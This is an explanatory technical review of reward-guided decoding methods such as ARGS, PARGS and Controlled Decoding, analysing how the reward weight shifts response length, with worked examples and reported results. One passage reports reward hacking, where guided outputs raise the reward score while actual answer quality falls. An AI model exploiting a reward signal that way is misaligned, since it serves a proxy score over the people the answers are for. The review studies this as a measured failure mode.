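# Reward-guided decoding: the weight on the reference model and its effect on response length

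## The reference model, the reward and the weight between them

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it writes, without retraining it. The language model, called the reference model (also the base model or reference policy), stays frozen and supplies its usual probabilities. A second model, the reward model, is trained on human or AI preferences and scores how good a response is. Decoding combines the two, making higher-scoring text more likely. A number called the reward weight sets how much the score counts relative to the reference model's probabilities.

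Reward-guided decoding is attractive mostly because it avoids the cost of retraining. Retraining a large model on preferences is expensive, and a developer may have to repeat it for each application, group of users or change in safety rules, whereas a reward weight can change from one request to the next. The side effects are less well understood. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that guide a model token by token. On the paper's main scores, all of these methods were less harmful than the unguided model but also less helpful. Short, evasive answers would produce that pattern, but Chittepu and colleagues published no response lengths, so this explanation is an inference. Testing it requires knowing how the reward weight affects length.

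### How a response gets written, and how it ends

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the prompt and the response so far to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token, or takes the most probable one in "greedy" decoding, then appends it and repeats. A prefix is the part of the response generated so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prefix before it.

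A response ends when the software draws the end token, which is part of the vocabulary and is chosen like any other token. Apart from a hard cap on the number of tokens, nobody sets the length directly. It depends on the chance of drawing the end token at each step, so anything that shifts those chances also changes the length.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale, so the training data consist of pairs. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the labeller's choice follows the Bradley–Terry model:

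P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of one point gives a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

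−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores one point lower.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding five points to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best guided model either. But doubling every reward has the same effect on decoding as doubling the reward weight, so the same weight can give very different amounts of guidance with different reward models. The loss also uses only finished answers, which is a problem for methods that need to score partial ones.

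### The objective and its solution

Call the reference model's distribution over responses p, and let q be any other distribution over responses to the same prompt. The standard objective rewards q for high scores and charges it for leaving p:

J(q) = (expected reward under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under q, of log(q(y) / p(y)). It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and each nat of divergence lowers the objective by β, the KL coefficient.

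The maximum has a closed form, and the shortest proof, in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), takes a few lines. Write the reward r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β) and pull it inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective becomes −β times the average, under q, of log[q(y) / (p(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it to get

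g(y) = p(y) · exp(w · r(y)) / Z, with w = 1/β

The objective then reads

J(q) = −β · KL(q ‖ g) + β · log Z

The last term does not depend on q, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals g, so g is the unique best distribution. Under g, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of w times its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

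At w = 0, every multiplier is 1 and the reference model is unchanged. As w grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response among those the reference model could have produced. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero for any w. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that maximizing expected reward under a fixed limit on KL divergence, rather than a penalty on it, has a unique solution of the same form, with w set so that the divergence reaches the limit.

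When w is moderate, the reference model still strongly influences the output. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. The reference model answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At w = 1, the answer is still slanted 77% of the time. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 reduces this to 31%.

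### Why anyone wants to stay close

Staying close to the reference model matters mainly because the reward is only an estimate of what people want, fitted on answers of the kind the reference model tends to write. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a main reason for the KL term, which keeps the output in the region where the reward model is accurate. They add that the term preserves variety, since without it the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The other common reason is fluency, because the text is grammatical and coherent mostly thanks to the reference model's probabilities, and a reward model may not lower its score when those qualities decline.

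Wang and colleagues tested the effect of large reward weights by running ARGS, a method that adds a reward to every token choice, on the model Qwen3-8B at weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GPT-4 compared the guided answers with unguided ones on 300 prompts. They saw no problem at 0.5. At higher weights, the average reward kept rising, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 rated as good as or better than the unguided ones fell below 40%. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the answers get worse. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented it but resulted in a lower reward score. Wang and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from over-steering, where the weight is so large that the text degenerates and even the reward falls.

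### Three answers

To see how the weight affects length, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, of 12, 80 and 250 tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At w = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the products are 0.1, 1.63 and 2.22. Dividing by their sum, 3.95, gives probabilities of about 0.03, 0.41 and 0.56. Mean length rises from 124 tokens under the reference model to 174.

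| Reward weight w | 12-token answer | 80-token answer | 250-token answer | Mean reward | Mean length (tokens) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 124 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 149 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 174 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 234 | 0.83 |
| very large | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 250 | 1.20 |

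These lengths are calculated from invented numbers, and they rise because the longest answer has the highest reward. If the rewards are reversed to 2, 1 and 0, mean length drops from 124 to 80 tokens at w = 1. The formula has no term for length, so the effect of w on length depends on how length and reward vary together. Differentiating the solution with respect to w shows that mean length changes at a rate equal to the covariance of length and reward under the guided distribution. In the table that covariance starts at about 49, so raising w by half a unit should add roughly 25 tokens, as it does.

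A stronger reward does not always make answers longer. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) measured responses from models that answer questions about images and found that they got shorter as the alignment objective got stronger, which the paper attributes to less padding. Whether responses get longer or shorter depends on the reward model and on what the reference model would otherwise have written, so it can't be predicted from the method alone.

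The KL column shows a drift of only 0.16 nats when answers are 40% longer on average, so a low KL divergence is weak evidence that length has stayed the same.

### Whole answers or single tokens

The solution g is a distribution over finished responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To draw from g in that way, the software would need g's own next-token probabilities, and these follow from adding up g over every response that begins with a given prefix. For a candidate token v the result is

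g(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) × average of exp(w · r(finished response))

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response after v. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) calls the corresponding factor in its own, more general formula the lookahead term.

The sum is easy with three answers. Suppose the 12-token answer opens with "Sorry" and the other two with "Sure". The lookahead factor is 1 for "Sorry" and 4.28 for "Sure", so the chance of opening with "Sorry" falls from 10% to 2.5%. Computing this probability for the first word requires the rewards of all three finished answers. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write has about 10^470 possible continuations. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the sums grow exponentially with length, which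 rules out computing them exactly.

Whole-answer methods avoid the sum by letting the reference model finish a response before the reward model scores it. The simplest, best-of-N, samples N complete responses, scores each and keeps the best. The reward model therefore scores only finished text, the kind it was trained on. Yang and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model whose tokens are independent of each other, that best-of-N comes close to the optimal solution as responses get long. The drawback is the compute needed to generate N responses and deliver only one.

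Token-level guidance writes a single answer and replaces the lookahead term with a guess. In the form Chittepu and colleagues give, each candidate token v gets

score(v) = log p(v | prefix) + w · s(prefix + v)

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The guess s comes from a prefix scorer, a model that puts a number on an unfinished response. Normalising now takes a sum over the vocabulary only, which is cheap. The methods differ mainly in where s comes from: a reward model trained on full answers and applied to fragments anyway, one trained on fragments, or one trained to predict the reward of the finished response.

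None of these guesses reproduces g in general, so Chittepu and colleagues call their own use of a token-level decoder a heuristic. Even a perfect prediction of the final reward does not quite reproduce g. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, set s to the expected final reward and show that this is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence at each token separately, a more restrictive problem than the whole-answer one. In the example, the expected reward after "Sure" is 1.33, and exp(1.33) is 3.79 rather than 4.28, so "Sorry" ends up at 2.8% instead of 2.5%. The gap is small here but widens when one prefix can lead to both very good and very bad endings, because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials.

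A subtler difference is that a token-level decoder rescales its probabilities at every step, while g rescales once, over whole responses. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing models to predict what reinforcement learning would produce, gives the exact correction. It multiplies the decoder's probability for a response by all the per-token normalising constants, then divides by the overall one. In tests on 96-token responses, the correction barely changed the reward, and in all six settings it moved the distribution further from the trained model that *PoEM* was trying to predict. Rescaling at every token may therefore matter less in practice than the quality of the prefix scorer, though six settings with short responses are limited evidence.

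Token-level guidance affects length because it also reweights the end token at every step. As a simplification, suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, which makes responses about 100 tokens long on average. If stopping scores one point lower than going on, then at w = 1 the chance falls to 0.37% and the average rises to 270 tokens. If stopping scores one point higher, the chance rises to 2.7% and the average falls to 37. No real model stops at a constant rate, but a small, steady bias at the end token clearly has a large effect on length. A prefix scorer that is slightly inaccurate on unfinished text could introduce such a bias in either direction.

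### Drift adds up over a response

The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between guided and reference probability is a sum over tokens. Averaging over responses from the guided model gives

KL(whole response) = expected sum, over tokens, of the KL divergence at that token

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this for a fixed number of tokens in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states it for responses of random length. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes explicit that the end token also counts, so a response of T tokens contributes T + 1 terms.

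A longer answer can therefore diverge further from the reference model. If the average divergence per token stays above some floor, total divergence grows at least in proportion to length, as *VeriCache* (2026) explains in a different context, the compression of a model's working memory. At 0.02 nats per token, an 80-token answer diverges by 1.6 nats, a 250-token answer by 5 and a 500-token answer by 10. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats, because they expected the guided model to be overfitting the reward beyond that.

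There is also a ceiling that grows with length. Wang and colleagues prove that if the scores lie between 0 and B and responses have at most T tokens, token-level guidance satisfies

KL ≤ T · B / β

At each token, the logarithm of the ratio is w times the score, minus the logarithm of a normalising constant. Scores are never negative, so the constant is at least 1 and its logarithm is at least 0. Each token therefore adds at most w · B, and the total over at most T tokens is at most w · B · T.

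The whole-answer solution g counts the reward only once, so the same reasoning limits its drift to w · B at any length. With w = 1 and B = 2, the limit is 2 nats for a whole-answer method and 500 nats for a token-level method writing 250 tokens. Both are worst cases, and actual drift is usually far smaller (0.16 nats in the three-answer example). A perfect lookahead term would remove the difference, because the normalising constants would then cancel from one token to the next. An imperfect prefix scorer doesn't guarantee this cancellation, so the same w can have a much stronger effect in a token-level decoder than on finished answers.

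### Symbols

Notation varies between papers. Rashid and colleagues, whose method is called PARGS, write β for the reward weight, so raising β strengthens guidance in their paper and weakens it in Rafailov and colleagues'. The meaning of λ varies even more. It is the reward weight in Controlled Decoding, the weight on KL divergence in Entesari and colleagues' work and in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), and a penalty on harmful content in Chittepu and colleagues' paper.

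| Source | Reward weight (w) | KL coefficient (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | w | β |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1/β | β |
| Wang and colleagues | 1/β, "reward strength" | β |
| Rashid and colleagues (PARGS) | β | 1/β |
| Mudgal and colleagues (Controlled Decoding) | λ | 1/λ |
| Entesari and colleagues | 1/λ | λ |
| *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* | 1/λ | λ |

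## ARGS: a reward added to every token choice

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, is about the simplest form of token-level guidance. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, took a reward model that had learned only from finished answers and used it, with no further training, as the prefix scorer. To choose each token, the software does the following:

1. It runs the reference model on the prompt and the prefix, and keeps the k likeliest next tokens.
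2. It appends each of these tokens to the prefix and gets a reward for each of the k extended prefixes.
3. It multiplies each reward by w and adds it to the reference model's output for that token.
4. It takes the token with the highest total (ARGS-greedy), or draws one at random with probabilities that rise with the totals (ARGS-stochastic).

Suppose a reply so far reads "I'd recommend leather gloves." With invented numbers and w = 1.5, the next step might look like this:

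| Next token | Reference probability | Reward of the extended prefix | log probability + 1.5 × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.31 |
| "They" | 0.20 | 2.8 | 2.59 |
| "Wool" | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.85 |

Unguided greedy decoding would stop here, while ARGS-greedy continues with "They". Under the reference model, stopping is 2.5 times as likely as "They", so "They" needs a reward advantage of more than log(2.5)/1.5, or 0.61 points, to be chosen. Its advantage is 0.8. ARGS-greedy can choose the end token only when it is among the reference model's k most likely tokens, however high the reward for stopping.

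ARGS runs the reward model k times for every token. Khanov and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1.9 times with k = 10 on a small model. Rashid (2026) reports in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* that 100 summaries took 32 minutes with ARGS and 2 minutes without guidance.

### Results on HH-RLHF

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a conversation. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies, then trained a reward model on the pairs. The reward model picked the preferred reply in 74.58% of validation pairs. The researchers set w = 1.5 and k = 10, which gave the highest average reward on validation data, and capped replies at 128 tokens.

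Average reward rose from 5.73 with greedy decoding to 6.87 with ARGS-greedy. Khanov and colleagues report this as a 19.56% improvement, but the percentage means little because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every reward would shrink the gain to about 7%. The gap of 1.14 points is more informative, because a gap of that size between two replies to the same prompt means a 76% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one, if the reward model is right.

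The evaluation used the same reward model that guided the decoding, so the gain partly reflects ARGS optimising for that model's score. At its last step, ARGS chooses a token partly for the reward of the whole text, which is close to the score the evaluation averages.

In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated the ARGS reply as good as or better than the greedy one on 64.33% of 300 prompts. Against two common forms of random sampling, top-k and nucleus, the figures were 54.33% and 55.33%. These figures count ties in favour of ARGS, so a method no better than its rival would score above 50%. ARGS may therefore have had little or no advantage over ordinary sampling. GPT-4's instructions also included rating "level of detail", which probably favours longer replies.

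ARGS-greedy also repeated itself less than greedy decoding, with a diversity score of 0.67 against 0.62. ARGS-stochastic was more varied (0.77), but its average reward was lower (6.56). In a separate test on smaller models, ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, against 5.88 for a model retrained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Raising the weight

When Khanov and colleagues raised w, average reward increased up to a point and then fell. They also measured coherence, the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the reply. Coherence did not drop much at weights of 0.5 and 1 but got worse when w was too large. Changing k from 10 to 40 made little difference.

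The fall in reward is evidence that the prefix scores are poor predictors of the finished answer's reward. Under the exact whole-answer solution g, mean reward changes with w at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so a larger w can't lower the mean reward. ARGS chooses one token at a time, and at large w it follows the prefix scores almost regardless of the reference model. If reward then falls, high-scoring prefixes must often lead to low-scoring answers. Khanov and colleagues similarly suggest that a high weight may favour short-term rewards.

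Rashid and colleagues ran a finer sweep with PARGS, their modification of ARGS, on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives average rewards.

| Candidates k | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 | w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 3.31 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 2.20 |
| 10 | −0.02 | 3.35 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.65 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.21 | 2.88 |

With k = 5 or 10 candidates, the reward levels off between w = 1.5 and w = 2, then drops by more than a point. With 15, it is still rising at w = 2.5, although Rashid and colleagues describe 2 as the best weight for every k. The turning point also depends on the models. In Wang and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, ARGS's average reward was still rising at w = 2. Neither sweep included response lengths, so there is no measured curve of length against w for ARGS or PARGS.

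### Scores for unfinished answers

The main objection to ARGS is that it scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained only on finished ones. Rashid and colleagues first presented this objection at a workshop in 2024. They proved that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on finished answers and still give an unfinished answer any score.

The proof treats the reward of a text as a sum of contributions, one from each token. The score of a prefix is then the sum of its tokens' contributions. Training constrains only the total for the finished answer, and infinitely many sets of contributions add up to the same total.

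In their example, the last token contributes the whole reward and every other token contributes zero. Such a reward model can rank finished answers perfectly, but at every earlier step it gives all the candidates the same score, so adding w times the score doesn't affect which token is chosen. The reward therefore affects only the last token, and the reference model writes the rest of the answer as if unguided.

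If that last token is the end token, the reward in the example has a large effect on length, because stopping earns the reward while continuing scores zero. Suppose again that the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, which gives a mean length of 100 tokens, and let w = 1.5. If every finished answer scores +1, the chance of stopping rises to 4.3% and the mean length falls to 23 tokens. If every finished answer scores −1, the chance falls to 0.22% and the mean length rises to about 445. The two reward models differ only by a constant that the training data doesn't determine, but in ARGS that constant can determine how long the answers are.

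The theorem only shows what can happen, so a real reward model may still apply some of what it learned to fragments. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut some of the pairs short and asked two people which fragment looked more promising. The reward model's ranking matched theirs on 50% of pairs cut at a quarter of their length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters, compared with 80% for complete summaries. Agreement on fragments was no better than chance, but there were only about ten pairs at each length, and people may also be poor judges of fragments.

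In English-to-German translation, ARGS scored lower than unguided greedy decoding on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation (29.4 against 31.7, with margins of error of more than 3 points). But on Reddit summaries, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57. That gain would be hard to explain if its prefix scores were pure noise, so they probably contain some useful signal, though how much seems to vary with the task.

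### PARGS: training on prefixes

PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling) keeps the decoding rule but changes how the reward model is trained. If a labeller preferred answer A to answer B, PARGS assumes that the first ten tokens of A are also better than the first ten tokens of B, and likewise at every other length. It therefore gives each prefix the label of its full answer and applies the usual loss to pairs of prefixes of equal length.

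With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, applying σ to the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that an answer beginning with the first prefix beats an answer beginning with the second, among the pairs in the dataset.

Inherited labels are often wrong for individual prefixes, since a losing answer may have started well. Rashid checked how often this matters by cutting losing summaries short and letting the reference model finish each one three times. The winning summary outscored all three completions in 62% of cases with the cut at a quarter of the length, and in 60% with the cut at half. A winner no better than a random completion would do this about 25% of the time, so the labels are informative. Still, in about four cases out of ten, at least one completion of the "worse" prefix scored at least as high as the winner.

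Rashid and colleagues also worked out what distribution the decoding rule samples from. Let g_i be the counterpart of the optimal solution g for texts of exactly i tokens. The probability that PARGS gives to a next token v is then proportional to a ratio:

g_i(prefix + v) / g_(i−1)(prefix)

Dividing one by the other leaves p(v | prefix) · exp(w · r(prefix + v)), times factors that are the same for every v. This ratio would be an exact next-token probability only if the numerator and denominator came from the same distribution. However, g_i is optimal for texts of i tokens and g_(i−1) for texts one token shorter, and the two generally assign different probabilities to the prefix they share. PARGS therefore doesn't sample from the whole-answer solution g. Rashid and colleagues accept this compromise to avoid summing over all possible continuations. The algebra holds for any prefix scorer, including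 the one in ARGS, so any advantage of PARGS must come from the training.

They compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), dialogues (HH) and general instructions (UltraFeedback). A separate reward model for finished answers scored the responses to 100 prompts per task. The table below includes Controlled Decoding, which predicts the final reward, and DPO, which retrains the language model. Rewards are comparable only within a column.

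| Method | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided (top-k sampling) | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-N (N = 10) | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

On TL;DR, PARGS scores clearly higher than ARGS and slightly higher than best-of-N. On HH, its lead over ARGS is 0.09 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.46), and best-of-N beats both by about a point. GPT-4's judgments on HH were similar. PARGS won 49% of comparisons against ARGS and lost 40%, while best-of-N beat PARGS by 53% to 36%. The HH reward model had about a twentieth as many parameters as the language model, which may have limited the token-level methods.

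PARGS's large lead over ARGS on TL;DR also shrank in later tests. When Rashid repeated the task with a newer reference model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, ARGS scored 1.46 and PARGS 1.56, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.19. The unguided model scored 0.98. Training a reward model on prefixes is better justified than using one trained on finished answers to score partial ones, but the evidence that it gives better answers is mixed.

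PARGS also has a theoretical weakness. Its inventors, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), prove in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that it may score the opening of the best answer below some other opening. Suppose the best answer and two poor answers share an opening, and a decent answer starts differently. In the data, the best answer beats the decent one, which beats each of the poor ones. The shared opening has then lost two comparisons out of three, so PARGS gives it the lower score.

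Whether this is a fault depends on the weight w. Under the exact solution, a prefix should score well if the reference model is likely to finish it well, so at moderate values of w, a prefix that usually leads to poor answers should score low. The single best ending determines the score only when w is extremely large. The more basic problem is that PARGS weights endings by how often they occur in the preference data, while the exact formula weights them by how likely the reference model is to write them. The proposed replacement, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best possible ending and scores every possible next token in a single run.

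### Where the answers end

The printed decoding algorithms for ARGS and PARGS run for a fixed number of tokens and never check for the end token. Following them literally would make every answer the same length.

The main loop in the official ARGS code, deeplearning-wisc's *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, runs 128 times whatever tokens it picks. If it picks the end token, it keeps generating, and the software drops the end token when it converts the tokens to text. The evaluation scripts then cut the reply where the model starts to write the user's next message, if it ever does. The script for unguided answers instead uses a standard generation routine, which normally stops at the end token. If these scripts produced the published results, guided and unguided answers ended under different rules, and a difference in length between them could come from the code as easily as from the reward.

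The sample replies in Khanov and colleagues' paper fit this explanation. In the six pairs, the greedy replies are 9 to 99 words long, with a mean of 46. The ARGS replies are 79 to 107 words long, with a mean of 92, which is about as much English as fits into 128 tokens. One ARGS reply, on winter gloves, has seven sentences in a row that begin "They are also". Khanov and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples are weak evidence about average length. The deeplearning-wisc scripts compute the mean reply length in characters, but the paper doesn't report it.

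Even with a proper stopping rule, a cap of 128 tokens would hide much of any increase in length. In the previous section's example, guidance raised mean length from 100 tokens to 270. The cap would lower these means to 72 and 102, so a 170% increase would appear as 41%.

PARGS training indirectly includes the end of the answer. When the two answers in a pair differ in length, Rashid and colleagues pad the shorter one to match the longer. At the later positions, the loss therefore compares an answer that has ended with one that is still going, and the label still depends on which full answer the labeller preferred. The reward model should learn to score continuing above stopping if labellers mostly chose the longer answer, and the reverse if they mostly chose the shorter one. This follows from the training rule, but Rashid and colleagues did not test it.

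The closest thing to measured lengths is a count of model calls in Rashid's thesis. These methods call the reference model once per token, so the mean number of calls per answer should equal the mean length in tokens. The counts are well below 128, which implies that his software did stop at the end token or some equivalent. Rashid gives no count for the unguided model.

| Method | TL;DR: mean reward | TL;DR: implied length (tokens) | HH: mean reward | HH: implied length (tokens) |
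|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 60.3 | 1.24 | 63.5 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 59.7 | 1.41 | 71.9 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 58.4 | 1.63 | 76.9 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 53.3 | 1.80 | 90.1 |

On HH, methods with higher rewards always produced longer answers, and on TL;DR they always produced shorter ones. We would expect this if guidance moves length towards whatever the reward model scores higher, such as more detail in a conversation and more concision in a summary. With four methods per task and many of the reward gaps within the margin of error, the pattern is only suggestive. We also can't tell whether ARGS and PARGS lengthen or shorten answers overall, because there is no count for the unguided model. The 2026 experiment, in which Chittepu and colleagues ran both methods with a harm penalty, leaves the same gap.

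## Controlled Decoding: predicted final rewards, and length as a reward

Unlike ARGS and PARGS, Controlled Decoding starts from a definition of what a prefix is worth. Its value, V(prefix), is the average reward of the finished answer if the reference model writes the rest without guidance. This value takes the place of the guess s in the token-level rule:

probability of v ∝ p(v | prefix) · exp(w · V(prefix + v))

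If v is the end token, the answer is complete and V is simply its reward.

Using predicted final rewards removes the effect of the reward model's zero point on length. In the previous section's example, two reward models that differed only by a constant gave mean lengths of 23 and 445 tokens under ARGS. In Controlled Decoding, the constant raises the values of stopping and continuing by the same amount, so it cancels, and the mean stays at 100 tokens. Guidance makes stopping more likely roughly when the current answer scores higher than the reference model's continuations would on average. An early version of the method, but not the later one, allowed a discount that shrinks the reward with every further token. The discount would make length depend on the zero point again, because shrinking a positive reward favours stopping, while shrinking a negative one favours continuing.

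### Learning to predict the reward

Computing V exactly would require averaging over every possible ending, so Mudgal and colleagues use one of two methods to train a prefix scorer to predict it.

CD-FUDGE, named after an earlier steering method, learns from sampled answers. The reference model writes complete responses and the reward model scores them. Training then moves the predicted value of every prefix towards the score of the response it came from, using the loss

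½ · sum over prefixes of (V(prefix) − r(finished response))²

The final reward of one response is a noisy label for its prefixes, since the same opening could have ended differently. With enough samples the noise cancels, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average reward over the possible endings. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this squared-error loss equals, on average, the gradient computed from the true expected rewards.

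CD-Q keeps the squared error but replaces the final reward with a target one token ahead:

target = sum over next tokens v of p(v | prefix) · V(prefix + v)

For a response that has ended, the target is its actual reward. This is a Bellman update, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. It uses the fact that the expected reward now equals the average of the expected rewards one step later.

In the three-answer example from the first section, a response that opens with "Sure" scores 1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. CD-FUDGE trains on labels of 1 and 2 and has to average them. CD-Q computes the average, 1.33, directly if its predictions for the longer prefixes are already right. They aren't early in training, and Mudgal and colleagues suggest starting with CD-FUDGE and switching to CD-Q later. CD-Q can also learn from responses written by another model, because its training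 target is calculated using the reference model's probabilities.

### Choosing among blocks

The same scorer can also choose between longer stretches of text. In blockwise Controlled Decoding, the reference model generates K continuations of M tokens each. The software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and repeats the process until the chosen block contains the end token. Mudgal and colleagues mostly used M = 32. If M exceeds the length of any response, the method becomes best-of-N.

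This version has no reward weight. The strength of guidance depends on K, with K = 1 leaving the reference model unchanged. For the divergence of each block, Mudgal and colleagues use a formula for best-of-N:

KL per block = log K − (K − 1)/K

For K = 6 this is 0.96 nats.

Blockwise selection also treats the end token differently from token-level guidance. The reference model draws it at its usual rate, and the scorer can only choose between finished and unfinished candidates. Suppose again that the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token. A block of 32 tokens then contains an end token 27% of the time. If the scorer always ranks finished candidates higher and K = 6, the response ends within any given block 85% of the time, and mean length falls from 100 tokens to about 21. If it always ranks unfinished candidates higher, the response ends only when all six candidates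 do, which happens in 0.04% of blocks. A biased scorer can therefore change length a great deal without changing the reference model's probability of drawing the end token.

### Length as the reward

Mudgal and colleagues tested the method with length itself as the reward. The task was to continue conversations from Reddit, with Google's small model PaLM 2-XXS as the reference model and another copy of it as the prefix scorer. A response of T tokens earned

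r = log(T / 1024)

A response of 1,024 tokens scores 0, and doubling a response's length adds 0.69 points. This reward would be a poor goal for a chatbot, but it is exact, so reward hacking can't confuse the result. Any failure must come from the decoding method or the prefix scorer.

The whole-answer solution g is unusually simple for this reward because the multiplier exp(w · r) equals (T/1024)^w. Setting w = 1 therefore weights the probability of each response by its length. For a reference model with a constant 1% chance of stopping, mean length would double from 100 to about 200 tokens at w = 1 and reach about 300 at w = 2. The KL divergence would be about 0.42 nats at w = 1 and 1.15 nats at w = 2. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they give an idea of how little KL divergence guidance needs to change length.

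In the experiment, both token-level versions of Controlled Decoding produced longer responses at the same KL divergence than retraining the model with PPO or DPO. Blockwise CD-Q did better still, about as well as best-of-N. With K = 6 it matched best-of-N with N = 50, so it needed roughly an eighth as many samples. This is less surprising given the formula for divergence, since best-of-50 diverges by 2.93 nats over the whole response, and choosing among six blocks three times, which takes 96 tokens, diverges by almost as much. With blockwise CD-Q, a user also sees the first text after 32 tokens instead of waiting for fifty complete responses.

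Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse. To find out why, Mudgal and colleagues gave both scorers finished responses and compared the predictions with the actual lengths. CD-Q's predictions followed the true lengths closely, while CD-FUDGE's were noisy even with the full response available. Picking the highest of K scores also tends to pick the largest errors, which probably explains why noise hurt the blockwise version much more than the token-level one.

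In another comparison, Mudgal and colleagues gave blockwise CD-Q and a DPO-trained model the same number of samples, four per block for CD-Q and four whole responses for DPO. CD-Q still produced longer responses at the same KL divergence.

More recent work targets a particular length instead of the longest possible response. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a scorer to predict length from a prefix and uses it to choose tokens. Its test set has 360 tasks that require an exact, minimum or maximum length between 32 and 1,024 tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, guidance raised the length score from 30.9 to 64.8 and cut the average deviation from exact targets from 71% to 44%. Combining the scorer with a method that makes eight calls to the language model reduced the deviation to 5.8%. An experimenter could therefore vary a harm penalty while holding length roughly constant, which would separate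 the penalty's effect from the effect of length.

### Helpful, harmless and longer

For a more realistic reward, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on the HH data, in which some labellers chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The reward model gives a single score for both qualities. They then used PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, to judge how often the guided response beat an unguided one.

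Token-level guidance did little to improve results with either scorer. Blockwise guidance improved them substantially, but it fell short of best-of-N at the same KL divergence. Smaller blocks generally made the trade-off worse.

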